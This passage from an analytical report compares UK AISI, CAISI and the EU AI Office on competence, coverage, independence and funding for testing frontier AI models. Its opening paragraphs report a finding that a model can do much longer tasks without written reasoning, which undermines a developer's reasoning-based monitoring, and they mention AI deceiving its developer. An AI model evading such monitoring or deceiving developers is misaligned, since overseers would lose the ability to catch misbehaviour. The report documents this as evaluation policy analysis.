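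Developers' safety documents are another source. In its section on alignment, or whether the model behaves as intended, the GPT-6 Astra card from September continues July's pattern of crediting tests to UK AISI but none to CAISI. The section also describes tests by Apollo Research. Elsewhere, OpenAI cites UK AISI's finding that Astra can complete much longer tasks than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, perhaps ten times longer. This worries OpenAI because it relies partly on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

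NIST tells CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and an AI that deceives its own developer doesn't clearly fit that description, so CAISI's absence from the alignment section is weak evidence about its competence. Credits for finding flaws in cyber safeguards are a fairer comparison because both bodies work on them, though the developer still decides whom to name.

### The EU AI Office's documents and contractors

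The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. In 2024, the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff working on regulation, safety, research and innovation. By Stan's count, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Their costs are part of the budget of the Commission's digital directorate, which makes them hard to compare with the US and UK bodies' budgets. If all 36 were graduate-level contract agents, their basic pay would total between €1.7 million and €3.9 million a year.

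The office contracts out much of its technical work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, to help it assess risks from general-purpose models. The contracts cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and manipulation, along with software for testing agents. The office can also call on the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, whose researchers study how to measure models' abilities and risks. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

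These arrangements let the office start before it has hired everyone it needs, and contractors may know more about biological weapons than a new recruit would. But the office's own staff must still choose the tests and defend the results if a developer challenges a fine in court. A contractor that also works for developers would have the same conflict of interest as a private auditor.

So far, the EU AI Office has mainly asked for documents, starting with formal requests in August. Developers that signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to give the office reports on their riskiest models, including their own test results. No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known.

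A small team can follow many models at once by reading developers' documents, and a good question can reveal a test that the developer never ran. But if a developer leaves out an important change, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's flight-control software, the office may not know to ask about it. Its legal powers will matter most when it has reason to doubt a document and the skill to test the model itself.

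### The three bodies compared

The table marks each body on competence, coverage and independence, using the public record up to early December 2026.

| Body | Competence | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | High, because it builds difficult tests, explains their limits and turned an accident into a new evaluation within weeks | Medium, because it tests leading American and Chinese models but publishes little on named models' biological risks | Medium, because it publishes findings that embarrass developers and itself, but needs their consent and ministers' support |
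| CAISI | High, because it checks its set-up carefully and separate British tests supported its finding on GLM-5.2 | Medium, because it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with a very small staff | Low, because developers can refuse access and the White House has removed a director and paused its reports |
| EU AI Office | Unproven, because no test of a frontier model is public | Low for tests, although it can request documents from any provider that the Act covers | Medium, because it can compel developers but belongs to the Commission, whose leaders also have political and trade interests |

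The mark for CAISI's coverage is the least certain. It should be higher if most of CAISI's 40 evaluations were thorough tests of unreleased models, and lower if many were quick runs of existing benchmarks. NIST could settle this by publishing the list of models, even without the results.

### How much money explains

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's money, but in 2026 its blog had about five posts devoted to testing named frontier or open-weight models, including the joint one on Kimi K3, compared with four for CAISI. The extra money shows up mostly in UK AISI's other work. Between February and late October it published about 40 posts, on subjects such as fraud, AI's influence on people, and how to keep agents under control. It also released several tools that other testers can use.

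CAISI benefits from some of the British institute's spending. It used the institute's Inspect software to run ExploitBench, and a version of a science test that the institute had published. The assessment of Kimi K3 relied on "The Last Ones", which the institute had built. Without the British budget, CAISI would have had to build more of these tools and tests itself, so its results overstate what an agency working alone could do on $15 million.

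Expert staff seem to be a larger expense than computing for this kind of test. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850, less than a CAISI specialist costs for one day under IFP's assumptions. Newer models may cost several times more, but the experts who build the range, contain the model and review what it did would still cost more than the computing. A budget increase that paid for chips but not people would therefore help CAISI much less than its size suggested.

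Funding also doesn't explain the most visible difference between the two bodies, which is that CAISI has tested American models but doesn't publish the results as reports. With six times the budget, it could test more of them in more depth, and the public might still not see the results. UK AISI wanted to check a repaired safeguard in GPT-5.5, but its funding gives it no power to insist on this or to make a developer hand over a model.

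The EU AI Office can demand access that the US and UK bodies must request, but to use that power it first needs staff who can decide which version of a model to ask for and how to test it. More money would help, though probably slowly, because the office also has to compete for specialists and follow the Commission's hiring rules. Its powers were only four months old in early December, so a lack of published evaluations is weak evidence that it has failed.

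Any ranking of these bodies is uncertain because some of their work may be secret. CAISI works with American intelligence and weapons specialists, and its most important findings could be classified. UK AISI also works closely with British security services. A body that does most of its work in secret will look worse here than one that publishes freely, even if its tests are better.

The bodies also work with different models. CAISI has agreements with American developers and can download many Chinese models, but its public work focuses on the Chinese ones because of the administration's priorities. The British institute can publish more about American models, partly because it has no order to focus on foreign competitors. The EU AI Office deals with companies that offer models in Europe, and may know a lot about a model's paperwork without having run the model. If each body published a count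 of its tests by developer, including secret tests, outsiders could at least see these differences.

The evaluations of GLM-5.2 come closest to a fair comparison of CAISI and UK AISI, because both could download the model and neither needed the developer's permission to publish. UK AISI tested long attacks in more depth, while CAISI covered more subjects, including biology, mathematics and hijacking. CAISI's work was comparable overall, on a sixth of the funding. But the comparison covers only one model and only tests that run as software, which a small team can repeat cheaply. A study with human volunteers would be a much harder test of what a $15 million budget can support.
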